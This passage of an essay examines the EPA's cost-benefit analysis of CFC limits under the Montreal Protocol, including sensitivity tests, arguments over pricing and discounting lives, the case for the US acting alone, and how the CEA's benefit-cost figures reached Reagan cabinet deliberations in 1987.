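| Discount rate of 1 percent | 10,908 | 35 | 10,873 |
| Discount rate of 6 percent | 54 | 5 | 49 |
| $2 million per life | 2,293 | 21 | 2,272 |
| $12 million per life | 13,761 | 21 | 13,740 |
| Value of a life grows half as fast | 1,746 | 21 | 1,725 |
| Low dose-response coefficients | 1,845 | 21 | 1,824 |
| High dose-response coefficients | 6,103 | 21 | 6,082 |
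| Slower growth in CFC use before 2000 | 3,056 | 18 | 3,038 |
| Fewer countries take part | 3,365 | 21 | 3,344 |
| Ozone loss capped at 30 percent | 1,947 | 21 | 1,926 |
| Adult death rates from all causes fall by 75 percent by 2100 | 1,110 | 21 | 1,089 |

The EPA made 25 runs that changed a single assumption. Only the 6 percent discount rate brought net benefits below $1 trillion. Raising the rate from 2 to 6 percent cuts the present value of costs to about a quarter and the present value of deaths avoided to about a sixty-fourth, because the costs come so much earlier. Even then, the EPA put the benefits at about 12 times the costs. (The rounded figures in the table give 11.)

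The 12 to 1 ratio of benefits to costs describes the whole policy, not its stricter parts. The EPA also ran every option with a 6 percent discount rate and a value of $2 million per life. Under those assumptions, the Protocol case prevents deaths worth $36 billion at a cost of $5 billion, for a net benefit of $31 billion. A freeze alone prevents deaths worth $31 billion at a cost of about $1 billion, for a net benefit of $30 billion. Halving CFC use and freezing halons together therefore add about $1 billion in net benefits, a difference small enough to come from rounding. These results support a freeze but give almost no basis for deciding whether to go further. The EPA ran none of these tests with its high-cost case, which would probably have turned the small gain into a loss.

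Other countries' participation in the treaty made little difference to American net benefits over the range the EPA tested. Lowering it from 94 to 75 percent among other developed countries, and from 65 to 40 percent among developing ones, reduced net benefits by only $75 billion. The treaty still had most of its effect in that run because every large user of CFCs was in a group that mostly complied.

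The costs were more sensitive than the benefits to the assumption that research into substitutes would slow the growth of CFC use. Without that assumption, the cost of the Protocol case rises from $21 billion to $51 billion. The increase hardly matters next to benefits in the trillions, but it would matter a great deal in a decision about the steps beyond a freeze.

Assumptions about medical progress mattered more. In one run, the EPA assumed that skin-cancer death rates would gradually fall 25 percent by 2100, which lowered net benefits to $2,612 billion. In other runs, it assumed lower death rates from all causes among people aged 35 and over. A 25 percent fall in all death rates lowered the benefits less than the same fall in skin-cancer death rates alone, presumably because people who survive other diseases live long enough to get skin cancer. The EPA thought that the reduction in skin-cancer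 deaths would require people to spend less time outdoors, at a cost it called "substantial".

The EPA tested only a narrow range of growth in CFC use. It lowered average world growth up to 2000 from about 4 percent a year to 3.4 percent but kept growth from 2000 to 2050 at 2.5 percent. It never tested a scenario in which governments acted late rather than not at all. The closest run capped ozone loss at 30 percent, as though something eventually stopped the decline, and this reduced net benefits by 44 percent.

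Testing assumptions one at a time can also hide the effect of several being wrong together. As a rough check, the reductions from four of the pessimistic runs can be multiplied together. These runs assumed low dose-response coefficients, a 30 percent cap, a 75 percent fall in death rates and slower growth in the value of a life. If the effects were independent, the value of deaths avoided would fall from $3,440 billion to about $170 billion, still more than four times the high-cost estimate. At a 6 percent discount rate, however, benefits might no longer exceed costs under the same combination. The result was robust to large errors in the science and medicine as long as the discount rate stayed low.

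### Objections to pricing and discounting lives

In *Priceless* (2003), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued that putting a dollar value on lives is morally obtuse. This and the other standard objections to such valuation have little to do with whether the EPA's calculations were correct. In a review of the book, Sunstein offered a qualified defence of cost-benefit analysis.

Values of a statistical life come largely from studies of wages. If workers receive $600 more a year for facing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, economists infer a value of $6 million. Ackerman and Heinzerling objected that many workers do not know their risks or have no better job available, so their wages do not measure how much they value safety. Some studies found that non-union workers received little or nothing extra for danger and that Black workers received much less than white workers, but this does not mean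 that these workers' lives are worth less. The method also leaves out what people would pay to protect their children and friends, and does not distinguish risks people choose from risks others impose on them.

Sunstein agreed that people's considered judgments as citizens may override what they pay as consumers, and that a low willingness to pay may only reflect poverty. But he thought that regulators who ignore costs and benefits are making "a stab in the dark". Studies had found that the United States spent $100,000 or less to save a life under some rules and tens of millions under others, though Ackerman and Heinzerling disputed those studies. In Sunstein's view, a common measure helps a government avoid spending heavily on a small danger while neglecting a large one.

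Most of these objections would raise the EPA's estimate of the benefits of controlling CFCs. Nobody chose to have a thinner ozone layer, and parents would surely have paid something to protect their children from it. If the $3 million figure was wrong for the reasons Ackerman and Heinzerling gave, it was too low.

The comparison can also be made without valuing lives. The EPA estimated the cost of a non-fatal basal cell cancer at about $4,000, a squamous cell cancer at $7,000, and a melanoma or a cataract at $15,000. In the Protocol case, the avoided cases are worth $77 billion, and avoided damage to crops, fisheries, plastics and ports adds $58 billion. The total is $135 billion, against costs of $21 billion to $40 billion. But a freeze alone would provide $118 billion of those benefits. The remaining steps would add $17 billion in benefits for $14 billion to $21 billion in costs, so they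 roughly break even. The case for some control of CFCs therefore did not depend on putting a price on human life, but the case for halving their use required either such a price or some other way of giving weight to the deaths.

Ackerman and Heinzerling object to discounting lives because lives, unlike money, cannot be put in the bank to earn interest. At a 7 percent discount rate, preventing 1,000 fatal cancers twenty years from now counts the same as preventing about 260 today. The EPA acknowledged that some analysts would not discount lives at all, so it also ran the analysis at 0 percent.

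Economists usually reply that they are discounting resources, not lives. Money that a country does not spend on CFC controls can be invested, and the proceeds can pay for more safety later. They add that if future lives count in full while money grows, it always seems better to wait another year and save more people, so nobody is ever saved. This argument is good for decisions over ten or twenty years but weaker over a century, because it relies on someone setting the money aside for the people the controls would have protected. The alternative to CFC controls did not include such a fund for skin-cancer patients in 2100.

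Another defence of discounting is that later generations will be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. The EPA assumed 1.7 percent annual growth, which would make Americans in 2075 about four and a half times as rich as in 1985. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the rise in income, that growth alone justifies a discount rate of about 1.7 percent, close to the 2 percent the EPA used. If the value falls faster, the rate should be higher.

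The EPA gave almost equal weight to deaths at any date up to 2075 because it increased the value of a life each year at nearly the discount rate. Critics of discounting might welcome this result, but they would probably dislike the reason for it. Deaths in 2075 count almost as much as earlier ones only because the people who die then will be richer, and the same principle allows a lower value for the lives of poor workers in wage studies.

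Counting only people already alive in the mid-1980s shows how much the result depends on the treatment of future generations. According to the EPA's tables, the Protocol case would prevent about 49,000 skin-cancer deaths in this group, or 1.3 percent of the total. If these deaths would happen in 2040 on average and preventing each is worth a constant $3 million, then preventing all of them is worth about $50 billion at a 2 percent discount rate, more than the whole cost of the Protocol case up to 2075. A freeze would prevent about 38,000 of them. Preventing the other 11,000 or so is worth about $11 billion, less than the $14 billion to $21 billion that the further steps would cost. People alive at the time therefore had reason to pay for a freeze out of self-interest, but going beyond it mostly meant paying to protect people not yet born.

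Another objection is that some risks can't be given a probability. Sunstein thought that regulators facing such a risk might do better to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The Antarctic ozone losses, which the EPA left out of its numbers, were arguably a risk of this kind in 1987, and a maximin argument for controls would have needed no numbers. But the rule is difficult to apply because controls can bring unfamiliar dangers too, in this case from whatever would replace CFCs. Sunstein made the same general point against the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible harms before the science is certain.

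### What the totals left out

The EPA's estimate of $58 billion in avoided environmental damage was mostly guesswork, as the agency more or less admitted. To estimate the loss of fish, the EPA took a study of anchovy larvae and applied the result to every major commercial catch, including lobsters and clams. For grain, it estimated the loss of soybeans and multiplied by 3.85 to allow for the larger market. It based the damage to ports from rising seas on studies of Charleston and Galveston, which it scaled up by the tonnage of cargo that other ports handled. These benefits are less than 2 percent of the total for the Protocol case, so errors in them hardly affect it. The errors matter more when deaths are left out of the comparison, but even then the value of avoided illness alone exceeds the cost of the Protocol case.

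Many effects had no dollar value at all. On the benefit side, the EPA listed:

- pain and suffering from skin cancer, and actinic keratosis, a common kind of sun damage to the skin;
- harm to the immune system;
- harm to people's lungs from ozone near the ground, which stronger ultraviolet light would increase;
- damage to forests, most crops, recreational fishing and the wider marine ecosystem;
- rising temperatures, beach erosion, the loss of coastal wetlands, and extra sea-level rise from melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica.

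The immune effects could have been important. Some evidence suggested they begin at doses of ultraviolet light too small to cause sunburn, and the EPA thought that people of every skin colour might be at risk, not only the white Americans in its cancer estimates.

The unpriced costs were fewer: temporary layoffs while factories installed new equipment, the administrative burden of the rules, and unknown hazards from the chemicals that would replace CFCs. The costs of layoffs and paperwork were unlikely to come close to the benefits. It was harder to put an upper limit on the harm from substitutes, since a toxic refrigerant could in principle have caused widespread harm. The EPA worked out how to assess these hazards only after it had published the final RIA. GAO reported that by November 1988 the EPA planned to put new chemicals through its standard review and to ask producers of the leading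 alternatives to share their test results voluntarily.

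## Whether the United States gained by acting alone

The EPA also estimated what would happen if the United States made all the cuts in the Protocol case and no other country made any. Americans would gain $1,373 billion and pay $21 billion, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Fewer skin-cancer deaths account for $1,324 billion of the gain, less illness for $29 billion, and less damage to crops, fisheries, plastics and ports for about $20 billion. The United States would get 38 percent of the benefits of the Protocol case at the same cost.

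This is an unusual result for pollution that crosses borders. A country that cuts such pollution pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it often does better to leave the work to others. The argument that Americans would gain anyway has four premises:

1. American cuts reduce ozone loss by enough to matter.
2. Other countries neither join in nor change how fast their CFC use grows.
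3. Only benefits to Americans count, including Americans not yet born.
4. The cuts cost the United States the same as they would under the treaty.

### How much ozone the cuts would save

A background paper for the Domestic Policy Council, held at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, put the American share of world CFC use at 27 percent. At the EPA's growth rates, American use without controls would be more than five times its 1986 level by 2050. The cuts would hold it at half its 1986 level, removing about 90 percent of American use in 2050 and roughly a fifth of the world's. Ozone loss in that year would fall by a third, from 15.7 to 10.3 percent. This reduction is proportionally larger than the cut in world use because, in the EPA's model, each additional kilogram of CFCs destroys more ozone as chlorine accumulates.

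But the ozone loss keeps growing. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how many years the American cuts would delay each level of loss, assuming the loss grows at a steady rate between the dates for which the EPA gave figures.

| Year | Loss with no controls (%) | Loss if only the US cuts (%) | Loss in the Protocol case (%) | Delay from US cuts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4 to 5 years |
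| 2050 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 1.9 | about 9 years |
| 2075 | 50 (cap) | 27.4 | 1.9 | at least 13 years |
| 2100 | 50 (cap) | 49.0 | 1.2 | at least 25 years |

Acting alone therefore postpones the loss of half the ozone layer by about a generation. That is worth a great deal to the people who live during the delay and very little to those who come later, as the EPA's estimates of skin-cancer deaths show:

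| Generation | Extra deaths with no controls | Prevented if only the US cuts | Prevented in the Protocol case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive in the mid-1980s | 66,000 | 21,300 | 49,000 |
| Born 1986–2029 | 855,700 | 396,200 | 815,500 |
| Born 2030–2074 | 2,818,300 | 787,900 | 2,784,100 |
| Born from 2075, deaths by 2165 | 1,464,400 | 78,300 | 1,459,600 |

American cuts alone would prevent almost half the deaths in the second group but only about 5 percent in the last. The EPA's main comparison covers only people born before 2075, so it leaves out the generation that acting alone would help least. In the separate account for later years, the US-only case has health benefits of $53 billion, compared with $680 billion in the Protocol case. Its benefits still exceed its costs, which are $7 billion to $13 billion. Combining the two accounts lowers the US-only ratio of benefits to costs from 65 to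 about 51 at the low cost estimate.

The 50 percent cap on ozone loss also affects the result. Ozone loss reaches the cap soon after 2100 with or without the American cuts, so under the EPA's method the cuts have no benefit after that. If ozone loss without controls went far beyond 50 percent, the cuts would prevent more harm than the EPA counted.

A lower ceiling on ozone loss would weaken the argument for acting alone much more than the argument for a treaty. If the loss stopped at 30 percent, as the EPA assumed in one test of the Protocol case, the Protocol would reduce ozone loss in 2075 by 28 percentage points instead of 48, compared with no controls. US controls alone would reduce it by less than 3 points instead of 23. A country acting alone mostly slows the loss, so it gains much less if the loss would have stopped anyway.

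### Leakage, and technology that spreads

Increased CFC use abroad, known as leakage, could have offset some of the American cuts. American chemical companies with idle plants might have sold more CFCs abroad. Makers of foam or electronics might have moved to countries without limits and shipped the finished goods to the United States. The EPA assumed no leakage in its US-only case, where foreign use grows exactly as it does with no controls.

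For the case in which the United States acted alone, the EPA also left out an opposite effect, the shift of research money to substitutes. In the Protocol case, this shift cuts growth in CFC use to three-eighths of the baseline rate in developed countries outside the treaty and to half in developing ones. The EPA thought developing countries would adopt the new technology if they needed it to export their products and richer countries shared it. Some of this would probably have happened under American rules alone. A foreign company that had to redesign its refrigerators for American buyers might have sold the new design everywhere.

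Either effect could have been large compared with the American cuts. On a rough calculation from the EPA's projections, if foreign use grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than expected, it would cancel the American cuts by 2050. If it grew 0.3 points more slowly, the fall in world use would nearly double.

However, if benefits fall in proportion to the net cut in world use, leakage would have to undo about 98 percent of the American cuts before costs exceeded benefits under the low cost estimate, or 97 percent under the high one. Much of the country's CFC use could not easily move abroad. In the White House paper's figures for 1985, weighted by power to destroy ozone, refrigeration and air conditioning made up 28 percent of American use and fire extinguishing 20 percent. Solvents and foam made up 42 percent, and foreign factories could more readily take over those uses to supply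 American buyers. Even if all of that 42 percent had moved, the ratio of benefits to costs would still be about 38 to 1.

The 1978 ban on most spray cans is a partial test, because the United States imposed it without a treaty. Canada and Sweden also restricted aerosols in the 1970s. According to the EPA, world CFC emissions then stayed fairly constant for some years before growth in cooling, foam and other uses pushed them up again. This doesn't establish how much leakage there was, but it fits the pattern in the EPA's projection, where cuts by a few countries gain time.

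### Whether acting alone would cost more

The weakest of the four premises is the EPA's assumption that the US-only case would cost the same as the Protocol case, $21 billion to $40 billion. The low estimate assumes that research into substitutes would slow the growth of American demand. The EPA kept that slowdown in full when only the United States regulated, even though a company developing a substitute would then have had a far smaller market. Without the slowdown, the Protocol case would cost $51 billion, and the same cost in the US-only case would give a benefit-cost ratio of about 27 to 1.

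If the United States had acted alone, American firms might also have lost business to foreign competitors that could still use cheap CFCs. A treaty would place similar limits on most competitors, and White House officials sought one partly to spare American industry this disadvantage.

The possible loss is hard to estimate, but an example gives its scale. By the industry's estimate, American businesses produced $28 billion in goods and services with CFCs each year. If foreign competition took 5 percent of that from 1989 to 2075, and the workers and machines involved found nothing else to do, the loss would be about $55 billion at a 2 percent discount rate. Added to the EPA's low estimate, it would bring the ratio down to about 18 to 1. The example is pessimistic in assuming permanent idleness, though it leaves out the growth in the output at risk as the economy grew.

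### Which people count

The EPA counted only benefits to Americans, which made the test harder to pass. American cuts would have thickened the ozone layer over Canada and Australia too, and a global analysis would have weighed those benefits against the same American costs. The EPA's result therefore does not depend on including benefits to other countries.

Whether the United States gained by acting alone depends on generosity towards later Americans, because nearly all of the $1,373 billion goes to people born after the mid-1980s. Among people alive then, acting alone would prevent about 21,300 deaths. Valued in the same way as the 49,000 in the Protocol case, at a constant $3 million each, these are worth about $22 billion. That is roughly the low estimate of costs up to 2075 and about half the high one, so the generation that had to decide would at best have broken even on deaths alone.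 If the value of preventing a death rises with income, as the EPA assumed, the figure is about $54 billion.

### The ratio under harsher assumptions

With the high cost estimate, the ratio of benefits to costs falls from 65 to about 34. Without counting avoided deaths, the avoided illness and environmental damage are worth about $49 billion, still more than either cost estimate. Without the environmental part, which was mostly guesswork, the remaining $29 billion is more than the low cost estimate but less than the high one.

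The case for acting alone is weaker at a higher discount rate. The EPA's ratio of about 12 to 1 at a 6 percent rate is for the Protocol, with $54 billion in benefits from avoided deaths and $5 billion in costs. The table of deaths by generation allows a rough estimate for the US-only case. At 6 percent, deaths avoided in the early generations account for most of the benefit, and acting alone would prevent 43 to 49 percent as many deaths as the Protocol in the first two generations. The benefit would therefore be about $25 billion and the ratio about 5 to 1.

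Several pessimistic assumptions together could erase the gain. At a 6 percent discount rate and $2 million per life, the EPA valued the deaths avoided in the Protocol case at $36 billion, so the American share would be about $17 billion. If the high costs were again nearly double the low ones, they would be around $10 billion. Leakage of half the cuts would then bring the benefits below the costs. No single one of these assumptions would erase the gain, and the treaty has more room for error than acting alone.

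### Worth the cost, but not enough to save the ozone layer

In a May 1987 paper, the officials who briefed the Domestic Policy Council wrote that American regulation alone "would not be effective in protecting the ozone layer". According to a set of background facts in the same folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, the American share of world CFC use was too small for the United States to have a significant effect on long-term emissions by itself.

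The EPA's later figures are consistent with the officials' view of the ozone layer. If the United States acted alone, about 2.5 million of the projected 3.7 million skin-cancer deaths would still happen. Ultraviolet exposure in 2075 would be more than 80 percent above its 1985 level, compared with 4 percent in the Protocol case. Acting alone would also do little to limit warming, since the EPA projected that the gases in the air by 2075 would still eventually warm the climate by 5.6°C, compared with 6.0°C with no controls and 4.4°C in the Protocol case.

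The officials were judging the cuts by whether they would protect the ozone layer, while the EPA's ratio compares the harm the cuts would prevent with their cost. Preventing 1.2 million deaths for $21 billion is a good use of money even if twice that number of people still die. Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a 2007 law review article, that no country could make significant progress on ozone by itself, especially in the long run, but that acting alone was still worthwhile for the United States.

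In its scenario for acting alone, the EPA assumed that the United States would cut CFCs in 1989 and that the rest of the world would still have no controls in 2165. It was more likely that other countries would follow the United States after some years. The early American cuts would then have kept long-lived chlorine out of the air in the meantime, and part of the benefit would have lasted. The EPA did not estimate the value of those early cuts.

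### What the figures imply about a treaty

Game theorists describe a choice like this by listing what a country gains for each combination of its own action and other countries' actions. The EPA's figures fill three of the four places for the United States. They are net benefits in billions of 1985 dollars at the low cost estimate:

| | Other countries do nothing | Other countries cut |
|---|---|---|
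| United States does nothing | 0 | No estimate |
| United States cuts | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Participation by other countries adds about $2,200 billion to American benefits and, on the EPA's assumptions, nothing to American costs. The United States therefore had reason to cut CFCs even if nobody else did, but it had a much larger interest in getting others to join.

The table gives no value for the case in which the United States benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own. If that case were worth more than $3,554 billion to the United States, its best plan would be to encourage a treaty and stay out of it.

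One of the EPA's other options allows a rough guess. With the rest of the world at half its 1986 use, a further American cut from 50 to 80 percent was worth $14 billion. The main American cuts would remove much more CFC than this further cut, because American use would otherwise keep growing. They would remove about two to five times as much, depending on the year, if American growth slowed as the EPA expected it to in developed countries outside the treaty, and four to sixteen times as much if it did not slow.

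Scaled proportionally, the main cuts would be worth $30 billion to $220 billion to Americans once other countries had made theirs. They would cost $21 billion to $40 billion, or about $51 billion if growth did not slow. The benefits would therefore probably still exceed the costs, but perhaps only narrowly. American cuts are worth the most when no other country is cutting, because they then prevent the damage that occurs as ozone loss accelerates. Once others have cut, the United States would lose much less by not cutting.

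In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Sunstein argues that the Montreal Protocol was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and some other important countries would gain from acting alone. His source for the claim about the United States is the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. The EPA's figures support that claim. The agency estimated that the United States would gain $1,352 billion by cutting CFCs while other countries did nothing, whereas a country in a prisoner's dilemma would lose by cutting alone.

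According to Sunstein, Barrett gives more weight than Sunstein does to enforcing the treaty and to leakage, the movement of CFC-using industries to countries outside it. If limits in member countries push these industries elsewhere, a country can profit by staying out, and the more countries join, the more business there is to attract. A treaty can reduce that incentive by restricting trade with outsiders. In this view, even a country that would gain by cutting alone needs a treaty that does more than list promised cuts.

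Smaller countries had much less reason to act alone. If a country had a fiftieth of America's population and CFC use, and the same income and skin cancer risk, its cuts would cost a fiftieth as much. But they would save only a fiftieth as much ozone, and a fiftieth as many people would live there to benefit, so its gain would be 1/2,500 of the American gain. Its benefits would be about 1.3 times its costs, compared with 65 times for the United States, and under the high cost estimate its costs would exceed its benefits. Many such countries could each have good reason to wait even though all of them would benefit from a joint cut, so the American figures don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma among them.

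Differences in health risk add to the problem. The White House background paper predicted that developing countries that wanted CFCs would give little weight to the common skin cancers, because darker skin protects against them. Their governments had other reasons to care about ozone, including the risk of cataracts and harm to crops and fisheries, but preventing these made up only a small part of the benefits the EPA could value.

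Some countries cut CFCs before a treaty required them to. Sunstein's source for this is a 1997 article by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*. The ozone layer is close to a pure public good, which is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In the standard theory of voluntary provision, each country cuts until one more unit would cost it more than it gains. Because each country ignores the benefits to others, total cuts fall short of what would be best for all countries together, but they need not be zero.

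Early cuts fit that theory, but they have other possible explanations. Countries had been negotiating over ozone since 1983, and a company that expected a treaty had reason to switch to substitutes before the limits took effect. Cuts made in the late 1980s may therefore reflect the coming treaty as much as national self-interest. Some cuts were also cheap, especially in spray cans, where substitutes already existed. A country's willingness to make those cuts is weak evidence that it would have halved its total CFC use on its own. The American aerosol ban, which came nine years before the Protocol, is better evidence of a willingness to move first, but it too covered the easiest part of the problem.

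Moving first can also weaken a country's position in later talks, because other governments have less reason to offer anything in return for cuts they expect anyway. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols, and a treaty based on 1986 use gave it no credit for the ban. Its remaining cuts were harder to make, while countries that still used CFCs in spray cans could start by cutting those. Some observers wanted the United States to insist on equal percentage cuts after everyone had given up non-essential aerosols. Others thought that countries with unrestricted aerosol use would never accept those terms.

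### When the EPA made the estimate

The EPA said in the final RIA that it included the US-only case "for comparison purposes only", because the Montreal Protocol already existed. The $1,373 billion figure must date from 1988, since it uses the higher growth rates the EPA adopted after the December 1987 draft.

The draft may have contained an earlier version of the US-only case. The EPA listed new growth rates, new cost estimates and extra tests of its assumptions among its major changes since the draft, but did not list the addition of a US-only case. This is only weak evidence, because the EPA may not have thought the case important enough to include. Even a figure from the draft would have come after the signing.

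The papers for the Domestic Policy Council's meeting of 20 May 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder, contain no estimate of the benefits and costs of acting alone, though they note that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to consider doing so. The CEA's benefit-cost ratio of about 100 to 1 was for a freeze and a 20 percent cut under the draft treaty. The papers don't include the calculation, but by that ratio the benefits of American cuts would have exceeded their cost even if they produced only a tenth of the treaty's benefits at the same cost.

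## How the figures entered the American negotiating position

The ratio of 100 to 1 reached White House officials in May 1987, when the American negotiating position was nearly six months old. On 28 November 1986, the State Department had authorised its diplomats to seek a treaty with three parts:

- a near-term freeze on the combined emissions of the most damaging chemicals;
- scheduled long-term cuts, perhaps as deep as 95 percent, that would spare only uses with no commercial substitute;
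- regular reviews of the science, which could change the schedule, the target or the list of chemicals.

Officials called this authority Circular 175, after the State Department's procedure for approving treaty talks. John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state, had requested it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later attached the request to a briefing memo, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987).

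Negroponte argued for deep cuts as a way to manage risk, and his case did not depend on putting a dollar value on the lives saved. Scientists could not say what level of emissions was safe, and the gases would go on damaging ozone for decades. Deep cuts would leave a margin of safety while research continued, and would give companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. He also thought deep cuts would avoid a dispute over fairness. If rich countries only froze their use, developing countries could demand a fair share of the market, but they would have less reason to expand an industry that deep cuts would soon make obsolete.

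American diplomats took this position through three rounds of talks. The last, in April 1987, produced a draft known as the Chairman's Text. It called for a freeze within two years of the treaty's entry into force, a 20 percent cut after four years and then a further 30 percent cut. The draft left open whether the last cut would come after six years if a majority of the parties voted for it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted to stop it. Much of the argument in Washington that spring was about this choice.

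### The agencies ask for a review

Some officials thought the State Department and the EPA had gone too far on their own. In a February 1987 memo, Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer on a White House fellowship, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified phasing CFCs down. He preferred a freeze. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes the memo.

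By 12 May, several cabinet agencies had asked the Domestic Policy Council (DPC) to review the American position. Ralph Bledsoe, the council's executive secretary, scheduled a discussion for 20 May. His papers are in the Reagan Library folder *330 – Stratospheric Ozone* (2024). An early outline included the option of delaying any action until more scientific information was available.

The EPA was also preparing to testify to the Senate that week. In a draft dated 8 May, EPA official Eileen Claussen gave preliminary figures, which she cautioned the EPA might still change. If CFC use grew by 2.5 percent a year, skin cancer would cause 2 million extra early deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. A global freeze would prevent 1.8 million of them, and halving world production would prevent 1.9 million. Claussen estimated that, up to 2000, a freeze would cost about $200 million and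 a 30 percent cut about $700 million.

### The CEA's memo of 15 May

A week later, the CEA produced its own comparison, with fewer deaths avoided and higher costs. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987), one of the CEA's three members, asked Bledsoe to add a paragraph on benefits and costs to the paper for the cabinet. Moore took the numbers of deaths from the EPA's risk assessment and put a value on them. The last column below divides each value by the corresponding number of deaths.

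| Step | Deaths avoided | Benefit (1987 dollars) | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and automatic 20 percent cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | $1.34 million |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | $1.35 million |

The implied value is already discounted, so it is lower than the value the CEA would have put on a death prevented immediately. Moore gave neither that value nor the discount rate, and wrote only that he had used standard assumptions.

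If the value of a life is held constant at $3 million, its discounted value falls to $1.34 million after about 41 years at a 2 percent rate and after about 14 years at 6 percent. Most of the deaths would probably have come much later, so the CEA must have started from a higher value, used a very low rate or, as the EPA did in 1988, assumed that the value of a life would rise with income. A cabinet member could not have told from the memo how much the result depended on this choice.

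The EPA's final analysis placed a lower value on each death avoided than the CEA did. It valued about 3.65 million avoided deaths at $3,440 billion, or about $940,000 each (roughly $1 million in 1987 prices). The EPA's total was larger than the CEA's only because it projected far more deaths.

For costs up to 2000, Moore cited an industry estimate of $1 billion for a freeze and an EPA estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion for a 30 percent cut. The EPA estimate is about five times the figure in Claussen's draft, and neither document explains the difference. Using the higher EPA estimate, Moore concluded that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would cost at most $13 billion in present value. He did not show how he got from $4 billion to $13 billion, but the larger figure presumably includes costs after 2000. Dividing $1,328 billion by $13 billion gives his ratio of about 100 to 1.

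He called this a lower bound on the benefits, since it left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and all damage to crops and the environment. It also used a conservative estimate of deaths. At the CEA's value per death, the 1.8 million deaths in Claussen's draft would have made a freeze alone worth about $2.4 trillion. But Moore's figures assumed that people would not change their habits, which raised the estimate.

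### Strong support for the first steps, weaker support for the next

About 93 percent of the benefit came from the freeze and the 20 percent cut. Moore gave a benefit of $106 billion for the further 30 percent cut, but no cost. He thought this cut also appeared economically justified on current knowledge, though with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs. On his figures, its cost would have exceeded its benefit only if it were more than eight times his upper limit for the cost of the first two steps.

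But Moore also wrote that estimates of the cost of substitutes would be much better after more experience, and that the 30 percent cut would come only after a scientific, technical and economic review. Officials could therefore quote him on the benefits to support deep cuts or on the review to support waiting. His analysis did not settle whether the cut should happen automatically or need a vote, because both versions in the Chairman's Text came after a review.

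Waiting for better cost estimates risked delaying substitutes for CFCs. The EPA had convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from four countries, and Claussen summarised its conclusions in her draft testimony. The panel thought the main obstacle to substitutes was the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, rather than technology. DuPont expected to sell a replacement for CFC-12 at $2 to $4 a pound, while CFC-12 cost about 70 cents. No company would build a plant to make the replacement unless regulation was going to make CFCs scarce. If regulation raised CFC prices enough, the panel thought, the new chemicals could be on sale within six years.

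The EPA argued that a freeze would not raise CFC prices enough to bring in substitutes, because users could use recycling and other cheap measures instead. It thought only a cut of 50 percent or more would be enough. If the EPA was right, the experience Moore wanted to wait for would come slowly unless governments first committed to the deeper cut. Interior, Commerce and two White House offices thought a freeze would be enough to make industry develop substitutes.

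### What the cabinet read

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, prepared the background facts for the meeting of 20 May. Some of Moore's paragraph went into them, as the folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library shows:

| Moore's draft | Background paper |
|---|---|
| 992,900 and 78,700 deaths avoided | Same |
| Benefits of $1,328 billion and $106 billion | "hundreds of billions" |
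| Costs up to 2000 of $1 billion (freeze) and $3 billion to $4 billion (30 percent cut) | Same |
| Total cost of the first two steps at most $13 billion | Absent |
| Ratio of about 100 to 1 | Absent |
| Further 30 percent cut appears justified, subject to review | Absent |

The new wording still said that benefits were much larger than costs. But "hundreds of billions" suggests a total below $1.3 trillion. The paper also listed benefits that would build up for more than a century alongside costs for only 13 years, and without the $13 billion figure, readers had no total cost to compare with the benefits. It also no longer gave the cabinet the CEA's opinion of the 30 percent cut, the step that divided the agencies most.

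The papers do not show who made the changes. Hostility is one possible explanation, since the National Security Archive counts OMB among the agencies that opposed a strong treaty, and caution is another. In the talking points in the folder of Beryl Sprinkel, the CEA's chairman, the value of the deaths is also in the hundreds of billions, a few lines before the ratio of 100 to 1.

According to the talking points held at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, the aim should be an environmental policy whose benefits outweigh its costs. They put the cost of a freeze at about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s, and the cost of a freeze plus a 30 percent cut at three or four times that. They advised continuing to negotiate along the lines of the emerging treaty, as long as the United States protected its interests on voting rules, exemptions for developing countries, the chemicals and countries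 covered, and trade. They also repeated Moore's judgment that the further 30 percent cut appeared justified and his reminder that a full review would come first.

### Hats and sunglasses

Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, led the opposition to deep cuts. According to *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*, the *Washington Post* reported that he favoured sunglasses and sunscreen, and in June the cartoonist Herblock mocked the idea by adding the advice "in case of nuclear war, just dig a hole". *TIME* later recalled that Hodel was ridiculed for reportedly preferring hats and sunscreen to a treaty.

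In June, however, Interior formally supported a freeze, and a 20 percent cut if a majority of the treaty's parties voted for it. The options sent to the President did not include relying on personal protection, but the reasoning behind the reported remark did appear in official papers. OMB's background facts for 20 May included the point that changes in behaviour had tended to increase skin cancer, so changes in behaviour could also reduce it.

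The death counts assumed that people's habits in the sun would not change. But on the CEA's figures, a freeze and a 20 percent cut would still have been worthwhile unless people prevented about 99 percent of the deaths themselves, at no cost. Covering up also has a cost, as the CEA pointed out in its talking points for 20 May.

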